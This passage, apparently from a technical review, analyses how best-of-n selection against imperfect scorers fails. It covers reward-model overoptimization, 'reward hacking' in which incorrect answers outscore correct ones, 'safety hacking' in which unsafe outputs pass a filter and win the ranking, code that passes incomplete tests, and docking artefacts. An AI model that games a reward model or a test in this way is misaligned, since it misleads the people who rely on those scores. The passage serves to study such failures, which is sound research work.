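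The example differs from the independent case only in that the best and worst candidates have more accurate scores. Selection works with independent normal errors because errors raise the scores of excellent candidates as often as those of mediocre ones. If errors never raise the scores of excellent candidates, mediocre ones with large positive errors score higher than they do.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that selecting for high scores can yield candidates far worse than mediocre, even when errors average zero at every true value. For any distribution of true values with a finite mean and no lower limit, some such errors make the expected true value of candidates above the score threshold fall without limit as the threshold rises. Suppose true values are standard normal, candidates worth more than zero get exact scores, and a candidate worth −v gets an error of either e^v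 or −e^v with equal probability. A score above 100 then requires a true value above 100 or below about −4.6. Values below −4.6 are rare, but values above 100 practically never occur, so a candidate who scores above 100 almost certainly has a true value below −4.6.

### The noisiest candidates win

*Whether or Where?* proves a general rule for normal errors. Suppose true values lie in a fixed range and errors average zero, with a standard deviation σ(v) that changes smoothly with the true value v. If σ(v) is largest at a single true value, the winner's expected true value tends to that value as the number of candidates n grows, whether that value is good or bad.

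The reason lies in how likely a candidate worth v is to score s. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that likelihood is

−(s − v)² / (2σ(v)²) − ln σ(v).

Expanding the square gives an s² term that depends only on the noise and an s term that involves the true value. At high enough scores, the s² term dominates, so a noisier candidate has the advantage over a better one.

Suppose again that half the candidates are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for the good candidates and 1.3 for the bad ones. To score 2, a good candidate needs an error of one standard deviation and a bad one needs about one and a half. To score 10, a good candidate needs nine standard deviations and a bad one only 7.7. The chance that a candidate is good peaks at 73 per cent, at a score of about 2.4, then falls to 62 per cent at a score of 4 and 17 per cent at a score of 6.

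This pattern arises easily when errors are proportional to the size of the true value. If the score is S = V(1 + ε), where V is the true value and ε is normal noise, the error is largest for the candidates whose true values are furthest from zero in either direction. Among projects whose true results range from a loss of 3 to a gain of 2, a large enough search therefore picks a project with a loss close to 3.

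The dependence can also help. If the best candidates have the noisiest scores, the winner's true value tends to the maximum as the number of candidates grows. *Whether or Where?* simulated both directions with searches of up to 512 candidates and true values spread evenly around zero. When noise increased with quality, the winner's true value was highest at 512 candidates in all six settings. When noise decreased with quality, the winner's true value had clearly declined by 512 candidates in four of six settings. The largest decline was 1.94 standard deviations of true value, which left the winner worse than a random pick.

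In one of the failing settings, the score still put 83 per cent of candidate pairs in the right order. A developer who checked it on ordinary pairs would have had little reason to worry.

### Correct and incorrect answers as competing groups

Yano and colleagues apply the same idea to problems whose answers are either correct or incorrect. They treat best-of-n as a comparison between the highest score among the correct answers and the highest score among the incorrect ones.

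Suppose each answer is correct with probability p. Among n answers, about np are correct and n(1 − p) are incorrect. Each group has its own distribution of scores, and best-of-n picks a correct answer exactly when the correct group has the higher maximum score.

The effect of a second answer is easy to work out. The scores matter only if one of the two answers is correct and the other is not. Let q be the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Going from one answer to two then changes the chance of a correct choice by

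2p(1 − p)(q − 1/2).

Accuracy therefore rises at first if q is above one half, which for normal scores means that correct answers have the higher mean. In a large search, whether the top-scoring answer is correct depends on the upper tails of the two score distributions. For normal scores, that answer comes from the group with the larger standard deviation. These two comparisons give four patterns.

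| Group with the higher mean score | Group with the larger spread | Chance of a correct choice as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct, or no difference | Rises towards 1 |
| Incorrect | Correct | Falls, then rises towards 1 |
| Correct | Incorrect | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect | Incorrect, or no difference | Falls towards 0 |

Yano and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" when accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy cannot change direction more often than the table shows, because the chance that an answer is correct changes direction at most once as its score increases.

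Accuracy can also settle between 0 and 1 as the number of candidates grows, if neither the highest correct score nor the highest incorrect score comes to exceed the other almost every time. The plateau under Laplace errors and the return to average under t errors are examples. With normal scores, this happens only if correct and incorrect answers have identical score distributions.

Independent errors give both groups the same spread. If the correct answers have the larger spread, the failure rate falls roughly like a power of 1/n. This is faster than with equal spreads but still much slower than with a perfect selector.

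### When the incorrect answers catch up

For the pattern that rises and then falls, Yano and colleagues estimate where the incorrect answers catch up. Let the correct answers' scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let the incorrect ones have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Using the square-root formula for normal maxima, and ignoring the fact that each group contains only some of the n answers, the two maxima are level when

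μ₁ + σ₁ √(2 ln n) = μ₀ + σ₀ √(2 ln n).

Solving for n gives the crossover count

n* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) ).

In the example with means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, n* is about 260. The next table shows how often the winner is correct in that example when half of all answers are correct.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that the winner is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 15 | 71% |
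| 100 | 68% |
| 260 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |

Accuracy peaks at about 15 candidates, long before n*, and stays above that of a random pick until about 3,600, long after it. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a rough scale, not the best number of candidates. The peak comes early because accuracy starts to fall once extra candidates replace correct leaders more often than incorrect ones, even if correct answers still win most of the time. Accuracy takes longer than n* to fall to that of a random pick partly because the square-root formula overestimates the true maxima. In this example, the two groups' expected maxima meet at about 2,750 candidates.

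The estimate is also very sensitive to the spreads. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.2 instead of 1.3, n* rises from 260 to about 270,000, and if it is 1.5, n* falls to about 7. To learn much from the formula, a developer would have to measure both spreads very precisely and know that the scores stay close to normal far out in the tail. Yano and colleagues nevertheless base a rule for stopping early on n*.

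### Rare faulty candidates that outscore the rest

The bad candidates need not have noisier scores in general. A few of them may simply exploit a fault in the scoring. If a share p of candidates outscore every sound one, a faulty candidate wins whenever the pool contains at least one, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent with 100 candidates, 63 per cent with 1,000 and over 99 per cent with 5,000.

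In the example of rare power-law errors, the faults affected good and bad candidates alike, so a candidate that won because of a fault was average. If only bad candidates can benefit from the fault, the winner is bad. For example, a product page that offers free kettles might get a huge number of orders and lose money on each one.

Even when faulty candidates are only average, they limit how many candidates a search should consider. Suppose that sound candidates are scored exactly and their true values are normally distributed, while one candidate in a thousand is faulty and of average quality. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate peaks at 2.28 standard deviations of true value, with about 130 candidates. It falls to 1.19 with 1,000 candidates and to almost zero with 5,000.

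Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, use the same formula to show that a small average error does not rule out a large error in the selected output. Suppose a scorer is exactly right about 999 outputs in 1,000 and overrates the other one by 2 points. Its root-mean-square error, the usual summary of a typical error, is only 0.06 points. But if a 2-point error is enough to rank an output above all the correctly scored ones, a search over several thousand outputs will almost certainly choose an overrated one.

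### A filter followed by a ranking

Developers sometimes use a safety model to reject dangerous outputs and a reward model to rank whatever passes. Wachi and colleagues study what happens when the safety model lets a few unsafe outputs through. They call it "safety hacking" when one of those outputs is selected.

The simulation has three classes of output. Safe outputs that pass the filter make up 39 per cent of the total, unsafe ones that pass make up 1 per cent, and the filter correctly rejects the remaining 60 per cent. The safe outputs have a true value of 0.8 and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe outputs that pass have a true value of 0.2, but their errors have a standard deviation of 1.

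With one candidate, an output that passed the filter was unsafe 2.3 per cent of the time. With 8,192 candidates, the top-scoring output that passed was unsafe 99.96 per cent of the time, and its average true value had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the outputs that passed kept the unsafe share near 2.3 per cent, however many candidates there were. The filter made the same mistakes throughout, so the increase came entirely from ranking by the reward model's score.

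This case also shows a weakness of the crossover formula, which ignores how common each group is. The formula gives an n* of about 1.3, which suggests that unsafe outputs should win almost from the start. But the two expected maxima meet only at about 500 candidates, because safe outputs outnumber unsafe ones 39 to 1 among those that pass the filter. A stricter filter would delay the crossover further, but as long as any unsafe outputs of this kind get through, a large enough search will find them.

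Wachi and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let t_n be a score level that may change with n. If the expected number of safe outputs above t_n tends to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones tends to infinity, the winner of a large enough search is almost certain to be unsafe. The result holds without assuming a particular distribution. If the condition holds for, say, 5 per cent of prompts, the overall rate of unsafe choices eventually reaches at least 5 per cent, however well the system handles the others.

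The simulation's errors are all normally distributed, but its designers chose the spreads by hand. The near-certain failure therefore demonstrates a mechanism and is not evidence of how common such spreads are in real reward models.

### A lighter tail that seems to make things worse

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which heavy-tailed errors lower the true value to its minimum. They call only this outcome "strong Goodhart's law", a name El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used more broadly.

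In their model, true values are exponential with a mean of 1, so the worst possible candidate is worth 0. Worse candidates tend to have larger errors. If the smallest possible error is 1, a candidate worth v has an error above x with probability

exp(−v(x^a − 1)), for x ≥ 1.

Across the whole pool, the errors follow a power law with tail index a. Among candidates that score above a high threshold t, the average true value is close to t^(−a). This average tends to zero as t rises because only nearly worthless candidates have errors large enough to pass.

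The average falls faster when the error tail is lighter. Above a score of 100, the average true value is about 0.01 when a is 1 and about 0.000001 when a is 3. When error is independent of true value, by contrast, heavier error tails do more harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the way error depends on true value can reverse the usual effect of the tail.

The reversal comes from comparing candidates at the same score. When a is 1, one candidate in a hundred scores above 100, but when a is 3, only one in a million does. A chooser usually decides how many candidates to generate, not what score the winner must reach, so it makes more sense to compare equal shares of the pool. The top one per cent of candidates are worth 0.01 on average when a is 1, 0.13 when a is 2 and 3.6 when a is 3. When a is 3, which gives the lightest of these tails, the errors are small enough for excellent candidates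 to reach the top one per cent on merit. Their advantage disappears in a larger search, where the top one in 10,000 are worth less than 0.001 on average.

A lighter tail therefore still helps in searches of moderate size, but it can't prevent the eventual collapse. For very large n, the average true value of the top 1/n of candidates is about 1/n whatever the tail index a is, because changing it stretches the errors without changing their order.

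### Is independent error the wrong model?

A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* praises the mathematics but objects to treating error as independent noise. The reviewer argues that a score usually fails because it behaves differently in different circumstances, and doesn't expect such errors to resemble independent noise at all. For example, smiles on human-looking faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate nothing in a world with far more lifeless copies of humans than real ones. Similarly, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but badly misjudge one written with superhuman skill at manipulation.

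*When is Goodhart catastrophic* had already acknowledged that true value and error are not independent in practice. Complicated plans probably vary more in true value and are harder to evaluate, so their errors should vary more too. Some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, such as a formal proof that a computer can check. In the discussion that followed, one of the post's two writers said they had not found a simple form of dependence to study instead, and thought the kind of failure the reviewer had in mind was more important overall.

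Another comment in the thread describes a model in which limited resources cause such a failure. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, assume that people value several things and that more of one always means less of another. If the score leaves some of them out, strong optimisation sacrifices those entirely. The commenter finds this unsurprising, because the model rules out improvements that involve no trade-off, which are common in real life. The model still shows how error can depend on true value. A kettle page has limited space, for example, so every line of exaggeration displaces a line that might have prevented a return.

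The results on dependence answer part of the objection. The lifeless copies and the manipulative proposals both have high scores and low true values, so they fit the models with separate groups. Those models don't require independence or heavy tails, and in them a score can work well on ordinary candidates and fail badly on extreme ones, as the reviewer suspected.

Gao and colleagues found that true quality eventually fell as optimisation against a reward model increased. Dependence might also explain how this happened even though the open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that outputs with large errors also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that heavy tails could be the cause instead, because a more thorough search might reveal them in the open models, or OpenAI's own reward models might have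 had them.

The rest of the objection stands. A developer must know how bad candidates score at the extremes to predict what a large search will do, and that is the hardest thing to learn from ordinary candidates. Another participant in the thread asked when any particular relaxation of independence would realistically arise. The same question applies to the models described here, because each assumes a convenient form of dependence and the conclusion changes with the form. Noisier scores ruin a large search if they belong to bad candidates but improve it if they belong to good ones.

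All these models also draw candidates independently from a fixed source. The manipulative proposal in the review more likely comes from a system that has learned what persuades its judge, and the share of such proposals would grow as the system learned. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search that steers later candidates towards high scores would amplify a filter's mistakes more than best-of-n does, but their theorems do not cover that case.

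## What experiments show as the number of candidates rises

According to the theory, the outcome of a large search depends on how rare extreme scores are and how good the candidates with those scores are. Researchers have measured both for reward models. Chemists have run a similar experiment on a far larger scale by scoring billions of molecules as possible drugs.

### How to measure a tail

A quantile plot compares a sample of scores with a reference distribution by plotting each sorted score against the reference value at the same rank. The points lie on a straight line if the two distributions differ only in location and scale. If the reference is exponential, the line flattens at the top when the scores have a lighter tail than the reference and steepens when they have a heavier one.

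For standard normal scores, the line's average slope falls from 0.6 between the median and the top 1% to 0.3 between the top 1% and the top 0.01%. For a power law with tail index 3, it rises from 0.9 to 3.7 over the same ranges.

The Hill estimator puts a number on a power-law tail. Let x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … be the scores in descending order. The estimate from the top k scores is

H = (1/k) · [ln(x₁/x_(k+1)) + … + ln(x_k/x_(k+1))].

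For a power law with tail index a, the logarithm of the ratio between a score and a threshold below it averages 1/a, so H estimates 1/a. Researchers don't know in advance where the tail begins, so they plot H for many values of k and look for a range where it levels off. With normally distributed scores, H keeps drifting towards zero as the threshold rises. Adding a constant to every score changes H but not which candidate wins, which is a weakness here because the zero point of a reward model's scale is usually arbitrary.

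### Two small reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues applied both tools to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models use to build text. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by the chat model Llama 7B.

The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. For the Llama texts, the exponential plot flattened at the top and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range, which would mean a tail index of about 5 if it were real. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight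 to the Llama texts because a working chat model is a more realistic source of candidates than random tokens.

Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. If true value and error are independent, a heavy upper tail in the error must also appear in the score. For any ordinary level v, a fixed share of candidates have a true value above v, so the chance of a score above x is at least that share times the chance of an error above x − v. Without independence, large errors and large differences in true value could cancel out, leaving a light-tailed score. Kwa and colleagues consider this possible but unusual.

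Rare errors may also be missing from the sample. If one text in 100,000 triggered an enormous error, a sample of 16,000 would contain no such text 85 per cent of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for high-scoring inputs directly, with a program that repeatedly changed tokens to raise Starling's score. The highest score the program found was only 2.24, for a text that was very improbable under the Llama model. Producing that text one per cent of the time would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence, as much as choosing the best of about 1.7 million candidates, and would raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search found no way to reach a huge score with little KL divergence, though a better search might.

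### Scores of correct and incorrect answers

Yano and colleagues used a much larger sample and also knew which answers were correct. Their public dataset has 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, almost 29 million answers in all. The problems cover school mathematics, competition mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models that ranked high on a 2025 benchmark scored the answers.

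The researchers fitted nine families of distribution to the scores for one part of the data, the older model Pythia-12B's answers to competition problems, treating correct and incorrect answers separately. They tested each fit with the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the tails. When Skywork's 8B model built on Qwen3 did the scoring, a normal distribution passed for 41 per cent of the sets of correct answers but only 9 per cent of the sets of incorrect ones. For the incorrect sets, a Student t distribution, which allows heavier tails on both sides, also passed for 9 per cent, while a skewed normal distribution passed for 41 per cent. Skew therefore explains their departure from normality better than heavy tails do.

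These fits describe the middle and near tails of the distributions. The published fit statistics imply that each fit used only a few hundred scores, so the fits provide almost no information about the top one in 10,000 scores.

Comparing the spreads of scores is more relevant to large searches. Yano and colleagues report that, across 18 combinations of a reward model and a set of answers, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18, but incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16. In about 71 per cent of individual cases, correct answers had the higher mean and incorrect answers had the larger spread. If scores are normally distributed, accuracy in such cases rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

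The next table shows figures for the Skywork 8B model. The tail ratio compares the length of a distribution's upper tail with that of its lower tail. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems.

| Problems and answering model | Mean: correct, incorrect | Variance: correct, incorrect | Tail ratio: correct, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 6.4, 2.5 | 2.2, 7.5 | 0.72, 0.71 |
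| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 8.3, 4.7 | 7.1, 12 | 0.70, 0.66 |
| MATH, Pythia-12B | −0.8, −5.2 | 19, 20 | 0.88, 1.3 |

On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers have more than three times the variance of correct answers' scores, but their lower tail is longer than their upper tail. Much of the extra spread comes from very low scores, and answers with those scores are never selected. On MATH with Pythia-12B, the variances are almost equal, yet incorrect answers have a longer upper tail than lower tail. Variance alone is therefore a poor guide to which group will produce the highest score, and the 71 per cent figure probably overstates how often a large search goes wrong.

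The crossover formula for normal scores gives equally varied estimates. For MATH with Pythia-12B, it predicts a crossover at about 40 candidates for the reward model RAMO. For Skywork 8B, the two variances are so close that reaching the crossover would take more candidates than anyone could generate.

### The rise and fall measured in 2022

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges as the standard for true quality. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on preference labels from the gold model. They then selected outputs by a proxy's score and measured how the gold score changed.

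For best-of-n, they found that the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd), with d = √D,

where D is the KL divergence from the original model, about ln n − 1 for large n. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and change smoothly with its size, so results from some proxies can predict results for others.

Since d grows roughly like √(ln n), the term αd matches the steady gain that the theory predicts for independent normal errors. The term βd² is a loss that grows roughly in proportion to ln n and eventually exceeds the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large as at the peak.

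Because the divergence grows so slowly with n, the curve falls much more slowly than it rises. If the peak is at 64 candidates, four candidates give 69 per cent of the peak gain, a thousand give 87 per cent, and ten thousand give 63 per cent. The gain reaches zero only at about 900,000. Beyond that point the formula falls below zero without limit, which is impossible for a bounded measure of quality, so it is reliable only within the range the experiments covered.

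Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β ln d). It needed more divergence than best-of-n both to improve the outputs and to damage them, but the relationship between proxy score and gold score was similar. A KL penalty during training raised the proxy score at a given divergence without measurably raising the gold score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a language model directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score in that study, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of the divergence.

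A fall in gold score shows that the proxy and the gold model disagree about highly selected outputs. It does not show what people would think of those outputs, because the gold model is a learned scorer with faults. α and β also change as the proxy improves. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the curve and its turning point must depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

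People preferred answers chosen from a moderate number of candidates. In OpenAI's experiments with WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions, choosing the best of four answers significantly increased how often people preferred the model's answers. Choosing the best of 64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning, although generating 64 answers also gave the model the advantage of visiting many more websites.

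### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Programmers often accept the first solution that passes a set of tests, instead of ranking all the solutions by score. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied what happens when the tests are incomplete. They had language models attempt each of HumanEval's short programming problems 200 times. They used the original tests to choose which solution to accept, and a much larger hidden set to check whether it was correct.

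Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact success rate for a single task. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. Choosing at random among the accepted attempts, the chance of ending with a correct solution after n attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^n).

This chance never falls as n grows, but it cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If a weak model's share is below a strong model's success rate on a single attempt, the weak model cannot catch up however many attempts it makes. Stroebl and colleagues found that several models could not catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. Weaker models wrote more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, mostly on a subset of tasks with poor tests.

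More attempts can do harm when a wrong solution carries a penalty. Stroebl and colleagues counted a correct accepted solution as a gain of 1, an incorrect one as a loss of c, and no solution as zero, with c set to 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. Accepting a solution is worthwhile on average only if its chance of being correct exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80 per cent when c is 4 and 89 per cent when c is 8.

Under this rule, the best number of attempts is finite because tasks vary in difficulty. Easy tasks are solved within a few attempts, so later attempts go mainly to hard tasks, where an accepted solution is more likely to be wrong. If every task were equally hard, extra attempts would either always help or always hurt.

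Suppose half the tasks are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80 per cent chance of passing and being correct. On the hard half, 5 per cent of attempts pass, and only one in five of those is correct. When c is 2, the average payoff rises from 0.37 with one attempt to 0.41 with two, then falls to 0.22 with ten and below zero with 25.

The experiment produced a curve of the same shape. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though Stroebl and colleagues left out the cost of computing. When the penalty for errors was high enough, the best number for some weak models was zero. The incorrect solutions that passed also had worse naming, comments and layout than the correct ones.

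Other ways of choosing have a similar limit. Iyengar reports that in a large enough pool of answers from Llama-3-8B, at least one was correct for 98 per cent of 128 competition mathematics problems, but the most common answer was correct for only about 43 per cent. Using several AI judges helped less than one might hope because the judges shared errors. In another set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of eight judges.

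### Accuracy with up to 8,192 answers

Yano and colleagues used their pools of 10,000 answers to test best-of-n at much larger values of n. For each problem, they repeatedly drew n answers, kept the one with the highest score and checked whether it was correct. The table shows the average accuracy over all cases and in the cases they classed as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
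|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-RM-RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy rose with each increase in the number of answers for all four reward models, but generating 256 times as many answers added only 3 to 6 percentage points. A perfect selector's accuracy rose much faster, so the pools contained many correct answers that the reward models did not select.

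The average combines cases that moved in opposite directions. In the hacking cases, accuracy stayed roughly level up to a few hundred answers and then fell steeply. A developer who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that more answers were always better.

The steep fall is less alarming than it looks, partly because Yano and colleagues grouped the cases by whether accuracy declined, which guarantees some of the fall. Also, if no answer appears twice in a draw, 8,192 answers drawn from a pool of 10,000 will include the pool's top-scoring answer about four times in five, so the far end of each problem's curve depends heavily on whether that answer is correct. Even a sound reward model would give a wrong answer the top score on some problems, and those problems would be in the declining group. The overall averages avoid this difficulty because they include every case.

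### Reward models that fail on code

*Whether or Where?* looked for failures across a wider range of tasks. It used public data with 32 answers per prompt, written by four language models from 2024, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, instruction-following and short Python programs. Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

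For each pair, the analysis compared how often the four highest-scoring answers were correct with the average for all 32. The top four did at least as well in 59 pairs and worse in the other six, all of which involved the Python task, MBPP+. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a correct program outscores an incorrect one, and loss is how much the share of correct choices falls from the best n to n = 32.

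| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Best n | Loss by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | 2 | 0.043 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.477 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | 1 | 0.045 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | 1 | 0.165 |

Eurus-RM-7B is the only one of the 65 models with a statistically clear rise and fall. The 95 per cent interval for its loss runs from 0.018 to 0.100. For Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, adding even a second candidate makes the result worse, and the evidence for this remains strong after correcting for the number of tests. The results for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B do not hold after that correction.

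In line with the formula for the effect of a second answer, the two models with a ranking accuracy above one half peak at two answers, and the four below it peak at one. Those four are bad at judging short Python programs, and an ordinary test on pairs of programs would have shown this. They include Nemotron, by far the largest of the six, so size did not guarantee good judgment.

Ordinary ranking accuracy was a good warning sign throughout. *Whether or Where?* tested how well several measurements predict where a search of 32 candidates would do worse than a smaller one on fresh prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the quality of the top-scoring answers reached 0.983 and ranking accuracy reached 0.972, a difference well within chance. The spread of scores in the upper tail, measured without checking which answers were correct, did no better than guesswork. This seriously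 limits analyses that measure only the shape of the score distribution, such as the quantile plots for Starling.

The incorrect programs with the highest scores were about 13 per cent longer than other incorrect programs, more often free of syntax errors, and more likely to include a description of the function. The reward models may have been giving high scores to code that looked good, although this comparison cannot show what caused the scores.

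Failures also depended on which model wrote the programs. When Llama-3-8B wrote them, Eurus's top four were correct 13 percentage points more often than average. When Claude 3 Haiku wrote them, the top four were correct 13 points less often than average, and accuracy fell by 0.178 between the best n and n = 32. For the other five reward models too, whether the top-scored programs were better or worse than average depended on the generator. A developer who replaces the generator therefore needs to check the reward model again.

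In a separate experiment, the model Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems, and four reward models scored them. When a reward model received both the question and the answer, no curve showed a statistically supported fall as the number of answers grew. Several curves peaked at a few dozen answers or fewer, but their later losses were under one percentage point and could have been due to chance.

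Changing the input to the reward model Tulu-3 8B was enough to make accuracy fall as the number of answers grew. When the model received only the answer, presented as if a user had written it, accuracy on the competition problems peaked at four answers and had dropped by 0.060 at 256. The clear fall disappeared when the researchers kept the usual layout of question and answer but replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. The unusual layout therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the missing information.

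Across the language-model experiments, larger searches did harm in a minority of cases, concentrated in code with weak judges or incomplete tests. These results are less informative about how common the problem is today, because the generators were all much weaker than current ones. A stronger generator could produce both more correct answers and more convincing wrong ones.

### Docking billions of molecules

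Drug discovery offers a test with far more candidates. Many drugs work by binding to a protein, and docking programs estimate how well a molecule would bind by fitting a model of it into the protein's surface and scoring the fit. Chemists then make a small number of high-scoring molecules and measure how well they bind, which is the true value here. This laboratory work takes much more effort than computing a score.

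The pool of candidates has grown because suppliers now list molecules they have never made but could make to order. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) compared about 3 million molecules in stock with libraries of more than a billion. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* puts the number of molecules for sale at close to 100 billion.

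Each tenfold increase in library size improved the best docking scores by about the same amount, as happens when scores have an exponential tail. The preprint of *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* also reports that, in simulations and real screens, artefacts (molecules that score well because of a flaw in the scoring method) take up more of the very top ranks as libraries grow. The kind of flaw seems to vary from one protein to another, which makes it hard to remove in advance.

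Practical Fragments (2024), a blog on drug discovery, describes such molecules as apparent winners that turn out to be completely inactive in the laboratory. *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) warns that rare artefacts can come to dominate the list of top-scoring molecules. For example, if one molecule in ten million outscores every genuine binder because of a flaw, a library of 100 million contains about ten such molecules and a library of 3 billion about 300. A chemist who tests the top 300 would waste about ten tests with the smaller library and nearly all of them with the larger one.

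Yet laboratory results from larger libraries have so far been better. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) describes a search of 1.7 billion molecules for inhibitors of β-lactamase, a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. The share of tested molecules that worked was twice that in an earlier search of 99 million, and the inhibitors were more potent and more varied. The larger search also found fifty times as many inhibitors, mostly because researchers tested 1,521 molecules instead of 44.

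The earlier search is a weak basis for comparison because only five of its 44 molecules worked. Its true success rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 per cent, so the real improvement could be much smaller or larger than a doubling.

*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* reports a similar comparison for a protein involved in pain and inflammation. A library of 2.6 billion molecules yielded more potent binders than one of 7 million, and some of them activated or blocked the receptor at low concentrations. None of the binders from the smaller library had a measurable effect of that kind. The researchers caution that they tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library.

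A larger search can produce both better results and more artefacts if binding improves with score over most of the range but worsens at the very top. In the cannabinoid study, the success rate rose with the docking score. Chemists also rarely test only the top scorer. In the search of 99 million molecules, they grouped the top million by similarity, removed those that resembled known inhibitors, and chose 51 different structures to make. Testing a varied selection, rather than only the top scorer, protects them from a flaw that many top-ranked molecules share.

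The comparison with best-of-n is also imperfect because the mix of molecules changes as the library grows, whereas best-of-n draws every candidate from the same source. Lyu and colleagues found that molecules resembling natural substances and existing drugs are 19,000 times less over-represented in the new libraries than among molecules in stock. This change may explain some of the difference in results between small and large libraries.

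### What a finite pool leaves open

Each of these experiments covers only searches up to a certain size. A limit proved in *Whether or Where?* implies that a fault that fills the top fraction δ of scores with bad candidates stays almost invisible until the number of candidates, n, approaches 1/δ.

The less precise a test is, the larger the fault it can miss. The interval for the loss with Eurus-RM-7B was about ±4 percentage points. The next table shows how common a fault could be and still cause a loss of no more than four points in the largest search tested.

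| Largest search tested (n) | Share of faulty candidates (δ) | Search size at which the fault usually wins (1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 780 | 780 |
| 256 | 1 in 6,300 | 6,300 |
| 8,192 | 1 in 200,000 | 200,000 |

In each row, the last number is about 25 times the first. A score can therefore pass a test of this precision and still select a faulty candidate most of the time in a search 25 times larger.

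Inspecting candidates one by one can also miss rare faults. If 10,000 inspected candidates show no fault, the true fault rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a search over a million candidates would include about 300 faulty ones.

Adding prompts makes a test more sensitive, but slowly. With the same number of candidates per prompt, detecting a fault one tenth as common takes about a hundred times as many prompts, because the statistical error shrinks only with the square root of the number of prompts. Drawing ten times as many candidates for each of the original prompts detects the same fault with a tenth as many answers in total as adding prompts would take.

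## What changes when candidates cost almost nothing

A firm that pays a copywriter for every product page will order only a handful, however its selection errors are distributed. When a language model writes the pages for almost nothing, price no longer limits the number of candidates. The best number then depends on how the errors are distributed and how much testing the firm can afford.

### How many candidates to buy

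Suppose that each candidate costs c to produce and that the firm can test any number of them equally well. With independent normal true values and errors, the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is s · m(n), where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws and

s = Var(V) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The firm should keep adding candidates as long as the next one raises this lead by more than c. Since m(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n), the next candidate adds about

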